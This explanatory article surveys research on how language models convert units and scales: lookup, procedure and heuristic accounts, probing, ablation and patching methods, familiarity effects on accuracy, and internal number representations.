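# How language models convert between units and scales, and whether they run the conversion rule internally

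## What is a conversion rule, and what would count as running it internally?

Unit conversion means restating a quantity in a different unit, such as 26 miles as 41.8 kilometres or 20 °C as 68 °F. Large language models do this routinely, either on request or as part of another task, such as translating a recipe or summarising a foreign report. They also convert between non-physical scales, such as different countries' school grades.

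A language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, and it learns to convert units and scales as a by-product, without anyone programming the conversions. A correct answer therefore doesn't show how the model got it. The model may have memorized "37 °C is 98.6 °F" from thousands of web pages, it may multiply by 1.8 and add 32, or it may combine rough patterns that happen to give the right number.

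### Kinds of conversion

A proportional conversion multiplies by a fixed factor. One mile is 1.609344 kilometres, so 26 miles is about 41.8 kilometres, and doubling the miles doubles the kilometres. An affine conversion multiplies by a factor and then adds an offset. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. Doubling the Celsius temperature doesn't double the Fahrenheit temperature, since 20 °C is 68 °F but 40 °C is 104 °F. The offset doesn't apply to differences, so a *rise* of 20 °C is a rise of 36 °F.

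A banded conversion assigns a label according to the interval in which a value falls. If a school gives a B for anything from 80% up to 90%, both 81% and 88% become a B, and the percentage cannot be recovered from the letter. Some scales have no common quantity behind them and are linked only by an agreed table or formula. German university grades run from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (fail), and the American letter equivalent of a 2.0 depends on which table or formula an institution uses.

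Ordinary software handles the first two kinds with one short procedure. Localize, a library for the programming language Elixir, converts through a base unit that the source and target share. It multiplies the source value by a factor and adds an offset to get the base value, then converts that to the target unit. Its documentation gives 32 °F to 0 °C as an example. With the kelvin as base unit, the Fahrenheit factor is 5/9 and the offset is about 255.37, so 32 °F becomes 273.15 K, and subtracting the Celsius offset of 273.15 leaves 0. The library returns an error if the two units have no common base unit, as with the foot and the kilogram.

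Several procedures can compute the same conversion. To convert 43.7 °C to Fahrenheit, the schoolbook method multiplies by 1.8 to get 78.66, then adds 32. Another method converts to the base unit first, giving 316.85 K. Someone doing it in their head might double 43.7 to get 87.4, subtract a tenth of that, and add 32. All three methods give 110.66 °F, so a researcher looking for an intermediate result inside a model has to decide which one to look for.

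### From prompt to answer

A language model receives text as tokens, chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a number. In Llama3-8B, a model from Meta with openly available weights, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is one token, according to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). Other models split numbers into single digits. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token after a given layer is called a hidden state.

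Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe what each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, does to these vectors. Leaving out some rescaling, the update is a sum:

hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately and often adds facts learned in training. In a conversion prompt, the number, the source unit and the target unit are at different positions, so attention has to bring them together at the position where the model produces the answer. Because each component adds its output to a running total, researchers can remove or replace one component's contribution and then run the rest of the computation.

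A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. An answer like 110.66 takes several passes. If the model writes "110" as a single token, the first pass must determine the whole-number part of the answer before any digit is written. Later passes take "110" as part of their input.

If a model first writes out "43.7 × 1.8 = 78.66", the intermediate result is in the text, where every later pass can use it. *NUMCoT* (2024) reports that this kind of chain of thought noticeably improved accuracy on problems with units of measurement. The question of internal conversion concerns answers that a model gives without writing out such steps.

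### Three hypotheses

Lookup means retrieving an output stored for a particular input. A procedure is a sequence of operations that computes the output from the input and the rule's constants, producing intermediate results along the way.

The remaining hypothesis is that the model uses a bag of heuristics. A heuristic is a cue that often predicts the right answer without implementing the rule, and a bag of heuristics adds up many such cues. Nikankin and colleagues proposed this account for arithmetic, as an alternative to both memorisation and a general algorithm. In Llama3-8B, they found a neuron (a single unit in an MLP) that becomes active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of all the number tokens in that range. No single neuron of this kind can answer "226 − 68", but many of them together give 158 the highest score. A model could use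 similar cues for temperatures. For example, a Celsius value in the forties gives a Fahrenheit value between 104 and 122, and one that ends in .7 gives a Fahrenheit value whose second decimal is 6. Enough of these cues would single out 110.66 as the answer for 43.7°C without any multiplication by 1.8.

The hypotheses agree about easy cases and come apart elsewhere:

| Test | Lookup | Procedure | Bag of heuristics |
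|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input, 37 °C | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Unfamiliar input, 43.7 °C | No answer, or the one for a stored neighbour | 110.66 | Close to 110.66, exact only if the cues suffice |
| Altered constant: the offset is 50 instead of 32, input 37 °C | 98.6 as before | 116.6, if the offset is an input to the computation | Somewhere between the old answer and the new |
| Typical error on 43.7 °C | 111.2, which belongs to 44 °C | 78.66, the offset left out | 112.66, right size and last digit, wrong in between |
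| Damage to one component | A few pairs vanish, the others survive | All conversions that need the damaged step fail in the same way | Accuracy sags, most on inputs that fit the lost cue |

Familiar inputs are nearly useless as a test, although people try them most often. Changing a constant in the rule is a better test, but only one outcome is conclusive. Suppose a model is asked to convert 37°C to Fahrenheit using an offset of 50 instead of 32. If it answers 116.6, it cannot have looked the answer up. If it still answers 98.6, it may have looked the answer up, or it may have run a working procedure in which training fixed the offset at 32.

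A model's errors reveal more about its method than its correct answers do, provided there are enough errors to show a pattern. If a model multiplies by a rounded factor, its answers are always wrong by the same percentage. Using 1.6 instead of 1.609 to convert miles to kilometres gives 41.6 for 26 miles and 416 for 260 miles, both about 0.6% too low. Heuristics instead produce errors where they conflict with one another. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) use such conflicts to distinguish the two explanations in a related task, deciding which of two quantities is larger. When 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m, the first has the larger number and the second has the larger unit, so a model that relies on those cues should make systematic errors on such pairs.

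Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect arithmetic answers. The incorrect ones had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, but the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker. One might instead expect a bag of heuristics to fail where it has no heuristic that fits the input.

A model can combine recall with computation, and some combination is close to unavoidable. If the prompt does not supply the factor 1.609, the model has to recall it before multiplying by it. A model could also recall the Fahrenheit equivalent of 37 °C but compute that of 43.7 °C. Or it could recall that 40 °C is 104 °F and add 1.8 degrees for each of the remaining 3.7. Nikankin and colleagues place their bag of heuristics between memorisation and algorithm, since each heuristic is a small memorised rule that covers many inputs. For scales that only a table links, lookup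 and procedure are mostly the same thing, because the rule is to look up the entry. The remaining question is whether the model uses a table in the prompt or one it learned in training.

For the other kinds, a model running the rule internally would have to give right answers on new inputs and also have a hidden state that holds an intermediate quantity the rule uses, such as the factor or the product. Changing that state would have to change the answer in accordance with the rule, and this would have to hold across inputs. (Whether a system that meets these conditions *follows* a rule, in the philosophers' sense, is a further question.) Researchers have three main tools for checking these conditions.

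### Probes

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method. To probe a conversion, researchers could run the language model on a few thousand prompts of the form "43.7 °C in Fahrenheit is", each with a different temperature, and save the hidden state at the last token after some layer. They would then fit a linear model to predict a number from each saved vector, such as the product 43.7 × 1.8 = 78.66. They would test this linear model on temperatures not used in the fitting, and repeat the process for each layer. A probe that fails at layer 10 and succeeds at layer 20 would suggest, but not prove, that the language model did the multiplication between those layers.

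This inference can fail for conversions because a linear probe can do the conversion itself. A linear probe weights the entries of the vector and adds them up. Suppose a probe can read the original 43.7 °C. Multiplying all its weights by 1.8 makes it read 78.66, and adding 32 makes it read 110.66, the Fahrenheit value. So a probe may find the Fahrenheit value in a hidden state that contains only the Celsius value. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a similar problem in grammar, where a probe for a word's grammatical category may actually detect which word it is and get the category as a by-product.

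Mixing several unit pairs in one data set helps, because the factor then varies from prompt to prompt, unless the probe's target is the logarithm of the result. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so a linear probe can compute that target from a vector that holds the logarithm of the number and the identity of the unit.

This problem affects the arithmetic experiment of Nikankin and colleagues less, because many pairs of operands share one result (226 − 68 and 200 − 42 both give 158), and relabelling a single operand can't produce it. Their probe picked the answer from 1,000 candidates. In Llama3-8B, it succeeded only at the last token and only from layer 16 on, about halfway through the model's layers.

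Belinkov describes a standard safeguard, the control task. Researchers train the same probe on scrambled labels and subtract its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real task. A small difference suggests that the probe is memorising labels instead of reading information from the model. Linear probes tend to do well on this measure, and more flexible ones tend to do badly. But the control detects only memorisation, so a linear probe that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by itself would pass.

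Even a clean probing result shows only that information is present in the hidden states, not that the model uses it. Hidden states hold a good deal of information that never reaches the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists examples, including cases where probes recovered correct answers while the model was stating false ones. Belinkov also reports an experiment in which probes learned to predict a property that made no difference to the task the model was trained on.

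*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent. The model might encode the product 78.66 in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or it might compute the answer using a different intermediate value.

### Ablation

Ablating a component means removing or neutralising it to see which abilities the model loses. To study temperature conversion, researchers would record how often the model answers conversion prompts correctly, then overwrite the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) or one group of neurons, and run the same prompts again. A sensible experiment also measures an unrelated ability, such as recalling capital cities. If that collapses as well, the component was doing something more general than converting temperatures.

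The overwriting value can be zero or the component's average output over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. But using the average can miss a component that a conversion depends on. If every prompt in the set converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, a component that only supplies the 32 has the same output each time, so replacing that output with its average changes nothing.

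Nikankin and colleagues used ablation to test their bag-of-heuristics account. They silenced all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time and compared two groups of prompts that Llama3-8B had answered correctly, those where the heuristic applied and those where it did not. As the account predicts, accuracy fell more on the prompts where the heuristic applied. On those prompts it fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and the researchers attribute the remaining accuracy partly to other heuristics that still supported the right answer.

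A small drop after ablation can also mislead, because other components sometimes take over when one is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation revealed less than a third of what the component normally does. If a model can convert 37 °C to 98.6 °F by either lookup or calculation, ablating just one of these paths might not change the answer, which could be misread as evidence that neither matters. Ablating the calculation path should have a clearer effect on 43.7 °C, for which the model is unlikely to have a stored answer.

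Large drops can also be misleading, because an unnatural replacement value can push the network into a state that it never enters in normal use. The failure that follows may be poor evidence of the component's usual role. The best measurements of this problem concern random noise, not zeros. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) disrupted prompts either by adding noise to the vectors of key words or by swapping in similar words, and then located the layers where GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, recalls facts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that hardly stood out with swapped words. In a smaller model, noise made an attention head that supports a task appear to hinder it. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words, though they call their evidence that noise breaks the normal mechanism tentative and do not dismiss the results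 that others obtained with noise.

### Activation patching

Activation patching avoids artificial values by taking the replacement from another real prompt. The basic experiment has three runs:

1. Run the model on "37 °C in Fahrenheit is" and save its hidden states. The answer is 98.6.
2. Run it on "20 °C in Fahrenheit is". The answer is 68.
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one hidden state, at one layer and one token, with the state saved in the first run.

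If the third run's output moves towards 98.6, that state carried information that distinguishes 37 from 20, and the model used it. Repeating the third run for other layers and tokens shows where the information travels. Heimersheim and Nanda advise tracking the difference between the two candidate answers' scores, because counting right and wrong answers misses a component that contributes a little without changing the answer.

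The experiment cannot detect what the two prompts have in common. Both ask for Fahrenheit here, so the patch traces the number but not the parts of the model that handle the units. Tracing the units requires two prompts with the same number but different units, such as "miles in kilometres" and "pounds in kilograms".

The direction of copying determines what is tested. Copying a state from the prompt with the desired answer into the other prompt tests whether that state is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while copying the opposite way tests whether it is *necessary* to keep it. The two tests can disagree, and in conversions they probably will, because a product needs both the number and the factor. If the prompts differ in both, restoring only one will not bring back the right answer, but corrupting either one will spoil it.

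A more precise version of the test looks for an answer that is correct for neither prompt. Suppose a researcher saves the state that seems to hold the factor while the model converts 40 pounds to kilograms (18.1), and inserts it while the model converts 26 miles to kilometres (41.8). If the patched model still answers 41.8, either the state did not matter or another part of the network compensated for the change. If it answers 18.1, the state carried the finished result. An answer of 11.8, which is 26 times the pound-to-kilogram factor, would mean that the model holds the factor separately from the number and combines the two.

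That would be strong evidence against lookup, but it would not quite establish multiplication, because a bag of heuristics with separate cues for numbers and units might also give an answer near 11.8. To distinguish the two, one would have to repeat the swap over many numbers and check how exact the results are.

Patching results hold for little beyond the prompts that produced them. They also tend to be incomplete. A circuit is the set of components that together produce a behaviour, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in that behaviour. The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B did better, recovering 96% of the full model's performance by their measure. However, they computed that figure only on prompts that the model already answered correctly, so it doesn't show how well the circuit accounts for the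 model's mistakes.

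## How much does accuracy depend on how familiar the conversion is?

To test whether a model can take a rule's constants from the prompt, researchers can compare its accuracy on a well-known conversion rule with its accuracy on an invented rule that has the same form but different constants. This test doesn't require examining the model's internals.

### A famous formula and a near-copy

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of that time, a number and asked for the result of one of two functions:

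f(x) = (9/5)x + 32

g(x) = (7/5)x + 31

The first is the rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and web pages contain many number pairs that follow it. The second doesn't correspond to any particular conversion. For x = 20, the first gives 36 + 32 = 68 and the second gives 28 + 31 = 59.

GPT-4 answered 33% of the inputs correctly for f and none for g. GPT-3.5 also did reasonably well on f and scored 0% on g. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), reports that each condition used 100 whole numbers drawn from 0 to 999. A score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below GPT-4's 33% on f.

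The two functions are about equally complex, so complexity can't explain the difference in accuracy. Both multiply by a fraction with denominator 5 and add a two-digit number, and both turn a whole number into an answer with at most one decimal place. If anything, g is simpler because its constants are smaller. (The shortcut of doubling a number and subtracting a tenth of the result works only for f, but people learn it for temperatures, so it is part of being familiar with the conversion.) GPT-4 was also able to multiply. In a separate test, it got 46% of products of two random three-digit numbers right, and 285 × 796 is harder to compute than 328 × 7/5.

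But the answers to f may have been more common in text, and so easier for a language model to produce. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which both functions had the same correct answers but different inputs. For instance, 59 is the correct answer for 15 under f and for 20 under g. GPT-4 scored 44% on f and 0% on g, and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%. Oddly, GPT-3.5, the smaller model, did better than GPT-4 on f, the Celsius rule, but the gap between the functions was as wide as before.

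The 2024 version added three models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus also showed a significant gap. Meta's Llama 3 70B did only slightly better on f than on g, a difference that chance could explain, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did badly on both. So not every model shows the gap, and a model can show it only if it can do the familiar conversion.

McCoy and colleagues had predicted the effect from how models learn. A model picks the output that is most probable given the input, and by Bayes' rule that probability is proportional to a product:

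P(input | output) × P(output)

In an exact task the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so it shouldn't matter how common an answer is in general. But a model only estimates that factor, and the estimate is noisy for a rule that was rare in its training data. Several answers then get estimates above zero, and the common ones have an advantage. If a model's estimate for g(20) favours 59 over 68 by two to one, but 68 is three times as common in text, the model will answer 68.

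This drift is clear in ciphers. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. When GPT-4 had to decode a rarely used shift, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead, once from *Hamlet*. Its mistakes on g are harder to explain. For 328 the right answer is 490.2, but GPT-4 gave 457.6. That doesn't match the Fahrenheit value (622.4), the product without the offset (459.2) or the result of adding 32 instead of 31 (491.2).

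The cipher results are also the closest parallel to changing a constant in a conversion rule. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in web text, the latter because Julius Caesar used it. A general procedure that takes the size of the shift as an input would be unlikely to produce such different scores. When two versions of a task are about equally common, accuracy is similar. GPT-4 sorted lists of numbers into ascending order with 82% accuracy and into descending order with 80%. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy, but into reverse alphabetical order with only 32%. In a large sample of web text, mentions of alphabetical order outnumbered mentions of the reverse by about 150 to 1.

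### Stored pairs, fixed constants or a practised chain

Familiarity could help for several reasons, and the difference in accuracy alone does not show which is right. GPT-4 may have stored pairs such as 20°C and 68°F, or it may run a procedure in which training fixed the constants 1.8 and 32. The difficulty may instead lie in doing two operations in a row without writing down the product in between, which GPT-4 had been trained to do with temperatures and little else. The prompts asked for a single number, so the model had nowhere to write the product.

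All three would produce the same scores. But the scores are evidence that GPT-4 could not use a general routine that reads both constants from the prompt, at least under these conditions, because such a routine would also have worked for g.

A model that relies purely on lookup is less accurate on rarer items. McCoy and colleagues measured this effect by asking GPT-4 for the birthdays of public figures, which cannot be calculated from their names. GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for the people mentioned most in web text and 23% of the time for those mentioned least. If the model converts temperatures by lookup, its accuracy should fall in much the same way between common temperatures and rare ones. The test of f and g did not vary how common the input was. However, McCoy and colleagues cite Razeghi and colleagues (2022), who found that models did better on arithmetic when the numbers in the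 question were frequent in the training text.

Memorized conversions for weather and fevers would have given GPT-4 a score of roughly 10%, because only about a tenth of the whole numbers from 0 to 999 are 100 or below. It scored 33%, so it either had memorized pairs well beyond the everyday range or was computing some of its answers.

In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues tested rare temperatures directly, using only inputs above 500 that were not multiples of 10. This excluded 99.8% of the Celsius–Fahrenheit pairs in a sample of web text. Every prompt gave the formula for f. One version began with a sentence saying that the task was to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, a second began with an uninformative sentence about returning an answer based on an input, and a third had no introductory sentence. Both models did much better with the temperature sentence than with the other two prompts.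 They also did better with the uninformative sentence than with none, so some of the apparent benefit of naming the scales may come from having any introduction at all.

McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have learned the function systematically but apply it more easily when the prompt mentions temperature. Or they may have memorised pairs of Celsius and Fahrenheit values, which they recall only when the prompt mentions temperature. The results on rare inputs favour the first explanation, but McCoy and colleagues say they cannot rule out the second, because the training data were so large that they probably included rare temperatures too. The formula itself is also a cue, since "multiply by 9/5 and add 32" rarely appears outside discussions of temperature, so even the prompts that never mentioned Celsius may have led the models to recall memorised pairs.

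Some of GPT-4's wrong answers in this experiment differ from the correct result only in the tens digit. For an input of 842, where the correct result is 1547.6, GPT-4 gave 1517.6 with no introduction, 1537.6 with the empty sentence and the right answer with the temperature sentence. For 558, it gave 1046.4 instead of 1036.4. For 977, it gave 1750.6 in one condition and 1780.6 in another, instead of 1790.6.

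A model that relies on a bag of heuristics would be expected to make this kind of mistake, but a model that follows the conversion procedure can also make it by slipping on one step. To convert 842°C to Fahrenheit, for example, you multiply by 1.8 to get 1515.6 and then add 32. Adding the 2 but losing the 30 gives 1517.6. The five errors printed as illustrations aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, but a few hundred, sorted by which digit was wrong, might be.

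### A model that writes out its reasoning

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had trained it to produce a chain of thought before answering. Users could not read that chain but could see how many tokens it took, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty.

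On the two linear functions, o1 scored about equally well and used almost the same number of tokens for each. Familiarity did matter on other tasks. When sorting was made harder by using only words that began with *i*, o1 did substantially better on alphabetical than on reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers, it did better with the common shift than with a rare one once the hidden message was an unlikely sentence. It formed acronyms almost as accurately from the second letters of words (99.9%) as from the first letters (100%), but used far more tokens with the second letters.

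McCoy and colleagues warn that scores close to the maximum can hide an effect, but they built harder versions only of the sorting and cipher tasks. A gap between f and g might therefore reappear with more awkward inputs, such as numbers with several decimal places. For the question of internal conversion, the larger limitation is that o1 could do its arithmetic in text. Its success with (7/5)x + 31 shows that a model can follow an unfamiliar rule when it has room to write, but not whether it could do so when answering directly. All of these scores come from models of 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how accurate current systems are.

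### Applying a rule, inferring it and stating it

*An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) gives reason to doubt that GPT-4's zero on g means the model could apply only rules it had met before. The study used 40 linear functions of the form ax + b, with a and b drawn at random from the whole numbers between −20 and 20, and tested each on five inputs from the same range. In one condition, the prompt gave the function and five worked examples. In another, it gave only the examples, such as −10 giving −213, 9 giving 167 and 4 giving 67, and the model had to predict the output for 15. (The function is 20x − 13, so the answer is 287.) In a third, the model first proposed a function and then applied it.

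With the function in the prompt, GPT-4-turbo was right 96% of the time. These functions were as arbitrary as g, so an unfamiliar rule is not enough by itself to make a model of this family fail. The arithmetic was much easier, however. Every multiplication fell within a 20 × 20 times table, which has only 231 different entries, ignoring signs and the order of the factors, and a model could plausibly have memorised them all. GPT-4-turbo was also a later version, was given five examples, and had no limit on the length of its reply. The two experiments suggest that an unfamiliar rule reduces accuracy most when the arithmetic is also hard and the model has to answer at once.

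GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was only 30% when it was given the five examples alone, although any two of them determine a linear function. Yet the model was good at finding the function when the prompt asked for it. The constants it proposed had rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.85 with the true ones, and its accuracy rose well above 30% when it was allowed to apply the function it had proposed. Apparently, the model did not infer the function and use it unless the prompt led it through those steps.

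Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo was more likely to predict the right output from examples when it could state the right function, and found essentially no correlation (0.0013). The model sometimes predicted correctly without being able to state the function, and sometimes stated the function but predicted wrongly. (GPT-4-turbo stated the right function too consistently to allow the same comparison.) So a model reciting "multiply by 1.8 and add 32" is poor evidence that it applies that rule when it converts 43.7 °C.

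In these experiments the examples were in the prompt, whereas a model sees the temperature pairs on web pages during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) imitated that situation by fine-tuning models (training them further) only on pairs of x and f(x). Afterwards the models could state a definition of f, combine it with other functions and compute its inverse. Memorized pairs don't include a definition, so training on pairs can evidently teach a model something more general than the pairs.

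This makes it plausible that GPT-4 extracted a rule from all the Celsius and Fahrenheit values in its training data, but doesn't show that it did. Given Liu and colleagues' result, we should hesitate to assume that a model uses the same mechanism to state a function and to produce its numerical answers.

### Facts in unfamiliar units

In everyday use, people usually ask a model for a fact in the unit they prefer rather than giving it a formula. The model has to recall the fact and the conversion factor, then combine them. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, tested this with three kinds of fact. They asked for the 2021 GDP per capita of 148 countries in 112 currencies. They asked for straight-line distances between cities in ten units of length, using 3,120 distances in Germany, Russia, China and Japan and 780 in the United States. They also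 asked for food prices in ten units of weight, using 2,413 prices from countries that sell by the kilogram and 369 from the United States. All of these conversions are proportional, but unlike the other factors, exchange rates change over time.

The seven models are Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and 7B, and Aya Expanse 32B and 8B, all with openly available weights. The B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers count the three models of 70B and above as large and the other four as small.

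When the models could choose the unit, they gave GDP in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17%. They always priced food by the kilogram or the pound according to the country. They always gave distances outside the United States in kilometres, and they gave 73% of American distances in miles. Bui and colleagues call these the default units and compared every other unit with them.

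They score answers by how close they are to the reference figure, not by the share that are correct. They convert each answer back to the reference figure's unit, take the percentage error, cap it at 100%, and subtract the average from 100. Suppose a country's GDP per capita is $40,000 and a model answers 30,000 euros. At the study's rate of 0.85 euros to the dollar, that is about $35,300, or 12% too low, so the answer scores 88. The table gives scores averaged over the seven models when they had to reply with only a number.

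| Fact | Default unit | Some other units |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per capita | US dollar 62.5 | Euro 53.1, Australian dollar 47.7, pound sterling 46.8, Uzbek som 1.3, Sudanese pound 0.9 |
| Food prices, kilogram countries | Kilogram 41.8 | Peittha (Burma) 28.2, pound 25.5, jin (China) 19.4, troy pound 13.1 |
| Food prices, United States | Pound 66.2 | Funt (Russia) 61.7, kilogram 56.8, jin 41.4, peittha 25.2 |
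| Distances, kilometre countries | Kilometre 63.8 | Mile 54.9, li (China) 44.7, Cape foot (South Africa) 8.6, ken (Japan) 1.0 |
| Distances, United States | Mile 78.6 | Kilometre 77.7, li 47.3, Cape foot 10.2, ken 2.1 |

The default unit scored best in 28 of the 35 combinations of a model and one of these five sets of facts. Models did much better with the currencies of rich countries than with those of poor ones. Asking in the language that goes with the unit did not eliminate these gaps. When the prompt was in Korean, Llama 3.3 70B still scored 38 points lower in won than in dollars.

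The table is hard to read as a ranking of units by familiarity, because the score for an unconverted answer also depends on the size of the conversion factor. A model that knew every dollar figure exactly but gave it as euros without converting would be 18% too high and earn 82 points. If it gave the same figure as Sudanese pounds, of which there were about 299 to the dollar, it would earn almost nothing.

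The results for weights suggest that an unfamiliar unit can score well if it is close in size to the local one. Few people outside Burma have heard of the peittha, yet it scored higher than the pound in the countries that use kilograms. A peittha is 1.63 kilograms, so a model that gives the price per kilogram as the price per peittha is 39% too low and still gets 61% of the points. If it gives the same figure as the price per pound, the answer is 120% too high and gets no points. In the American data, the funt, an obsolete Russian unit about a tenth lighter than the pound, scored higher than the kilogram.

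The size of the conversion factor doesn't fully explain accuracy either. There are 3,176 Cape feet to the kilometre and only 550 ken, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 43.8 in Cape feet and 0.3 in ken on distances in the kilometre countries. A Cape foot is about 3% longer than an ordinary foot. Perhaps the model used the factor for the ordinary foot, which would have appeared often in its training data, and had no similarly familiar unit close to the ken. If so, accuracy depended on whether the model could recall a usable factor, however large.

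Bui and colleagues also separated failure to recall a fact from failure to convert it, using scores in the default unit as the baseline for recall. The large models averaged 74.7 points for GDP in dollars, so they lost about a quarter of the points before any conversion. In the other currencies their average fell by 72%, to roughly 21 points, and this further loss came from the conversion. The researchers then split the task into separate questions. They asked for the fact in its default unit, then for the exchange rate or conversion factor, and finally told the model to convert the fact using the numbers it had just given. In another condition, they asked for a short explanation before the answer (a chain of thought). The figures below show how far the average score in the other units was from the same models' score in the default unit with a direct answer.

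| Fact and default unit | Large, direct answer | Large, separate questions | Large, chain of thought | Small, direct answer | Small, separate questions | Small, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, US dollar | −72% | 0% | +1% | −77% | −31% | −44% |
| Food, kilogram | −59% | −5% | −8% | −33% | −18% | −14% |
| Food, pound | −29% | −5% | −9% | −34% | −19% | −33% |
| Distance, kilometre | −58% | −8% | −4% | −64% | −32% | −42% |
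| Distance, mile | −73% | −7% | −8% | −74% | −35% | −50% |

For the large models, nearly all of the loss disappeared. They could state the fact, produce a usable conversion factor, and do the arithmetic once both numbers were in the text, but they could not reliably do all three within a direct answer. A low score in an unfamiliar unit is therefore weak evidence that a large model lacks the factor, because it may have the factor but fail to use it without writing it down.

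The remedy costs money because the model produces more text. At one provider's prices for Llama 3.3 70B, a chain of thought added about 300% to the cost of a currency answer and about 200% for weights and lengths, while the separate questions added between 180% and 199%. The explanations usually began from the default unit. In 91% of currency questions, the models started in US dollars and converted from there, so users of other currencies pay for the extra steps.

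The small models recovered less. Even with separate questions, they remained about a third below their baseline for currencies and distances, so some of them recalled the wrong factor, or recalled the right one and multiplied incorrectly. The averages do not show how common each error was.

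## How are numbers and units represented inside the model?

A model that converts 26 miles to 41.8 kilometres without writing out any steps has to represent the number 26 in its hidden states, and how it does so affects which conversions are easy. Researchers have found several forms of representation, or codes, in the same models. Some represent a number's approximate size and others its exact digits. Researchers know much less about how models encode units. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models with 1 to 15 billion parameters.

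### Size on a logarithmic scale

Multiplying a number by ten adds 1 to its base-10 logarithm, which is 1 for 10, 2 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, 1 and 10 are therefore as far apart as 100 and 1,000.

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict a number's logarithm from the hidden state at its last digit. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half were within 1% of the true number at any layer. "Linearly" in the title means that a linear probe can read the value, not that the model spaces numbers evenly, since the probe's target was a logarithm.

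The strong correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that could read only a number's digit count would account for about 99% of the variation in the logarithm if the numbers are spread evenly within each digit count. At the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions clustered by digit count, but by layer 10 they closely followed the numbers themselves.

A probe trained on logarithms may favor logarithmic spacing. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) instead used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most, without using the numbers' values. In five of six models, position along that direction closely followed the order of the numbers, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, while Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.41. The researchers then measured the factor by which the gaps between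 successive powers of ten grow, which would be 10 if numbers were evenly spaced and 1 if the spacing were logarithmic. The measured factors ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, so the spacing was close to logarithmic or even more compressed. With a method that targets the plain numbers, the factors rose to between 1.15 and 14.87, so the measured spacing depends partly on the probe.

AlQuabeh and colleagues also tested random letter strings of the same lengths as the numbers. In every model, the main direction explained less of the variation among the letter strings than among the numbers. But in Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B it still put the strings roughly in order of length (0.89), so part of the "number line" in those models may encode length.

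*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), a single-author preprint, found similar compression by measuring distances between hidden states. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the distance between two numbers' states correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with the difference in their logarithms at the best layers, and at only 0.51 to 0.69 with the plain difference. *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern in ALBERT, an older and much smaller model.

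The compression may come from the training text, where small numbers are far more common than large ones. *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, by Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, compares number frequencies in four training corpora with the spacing of numbers in nine models. The evidence is still correlational, because no one in these studies trained a model on text with different number frequencies.

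### Digits and waves

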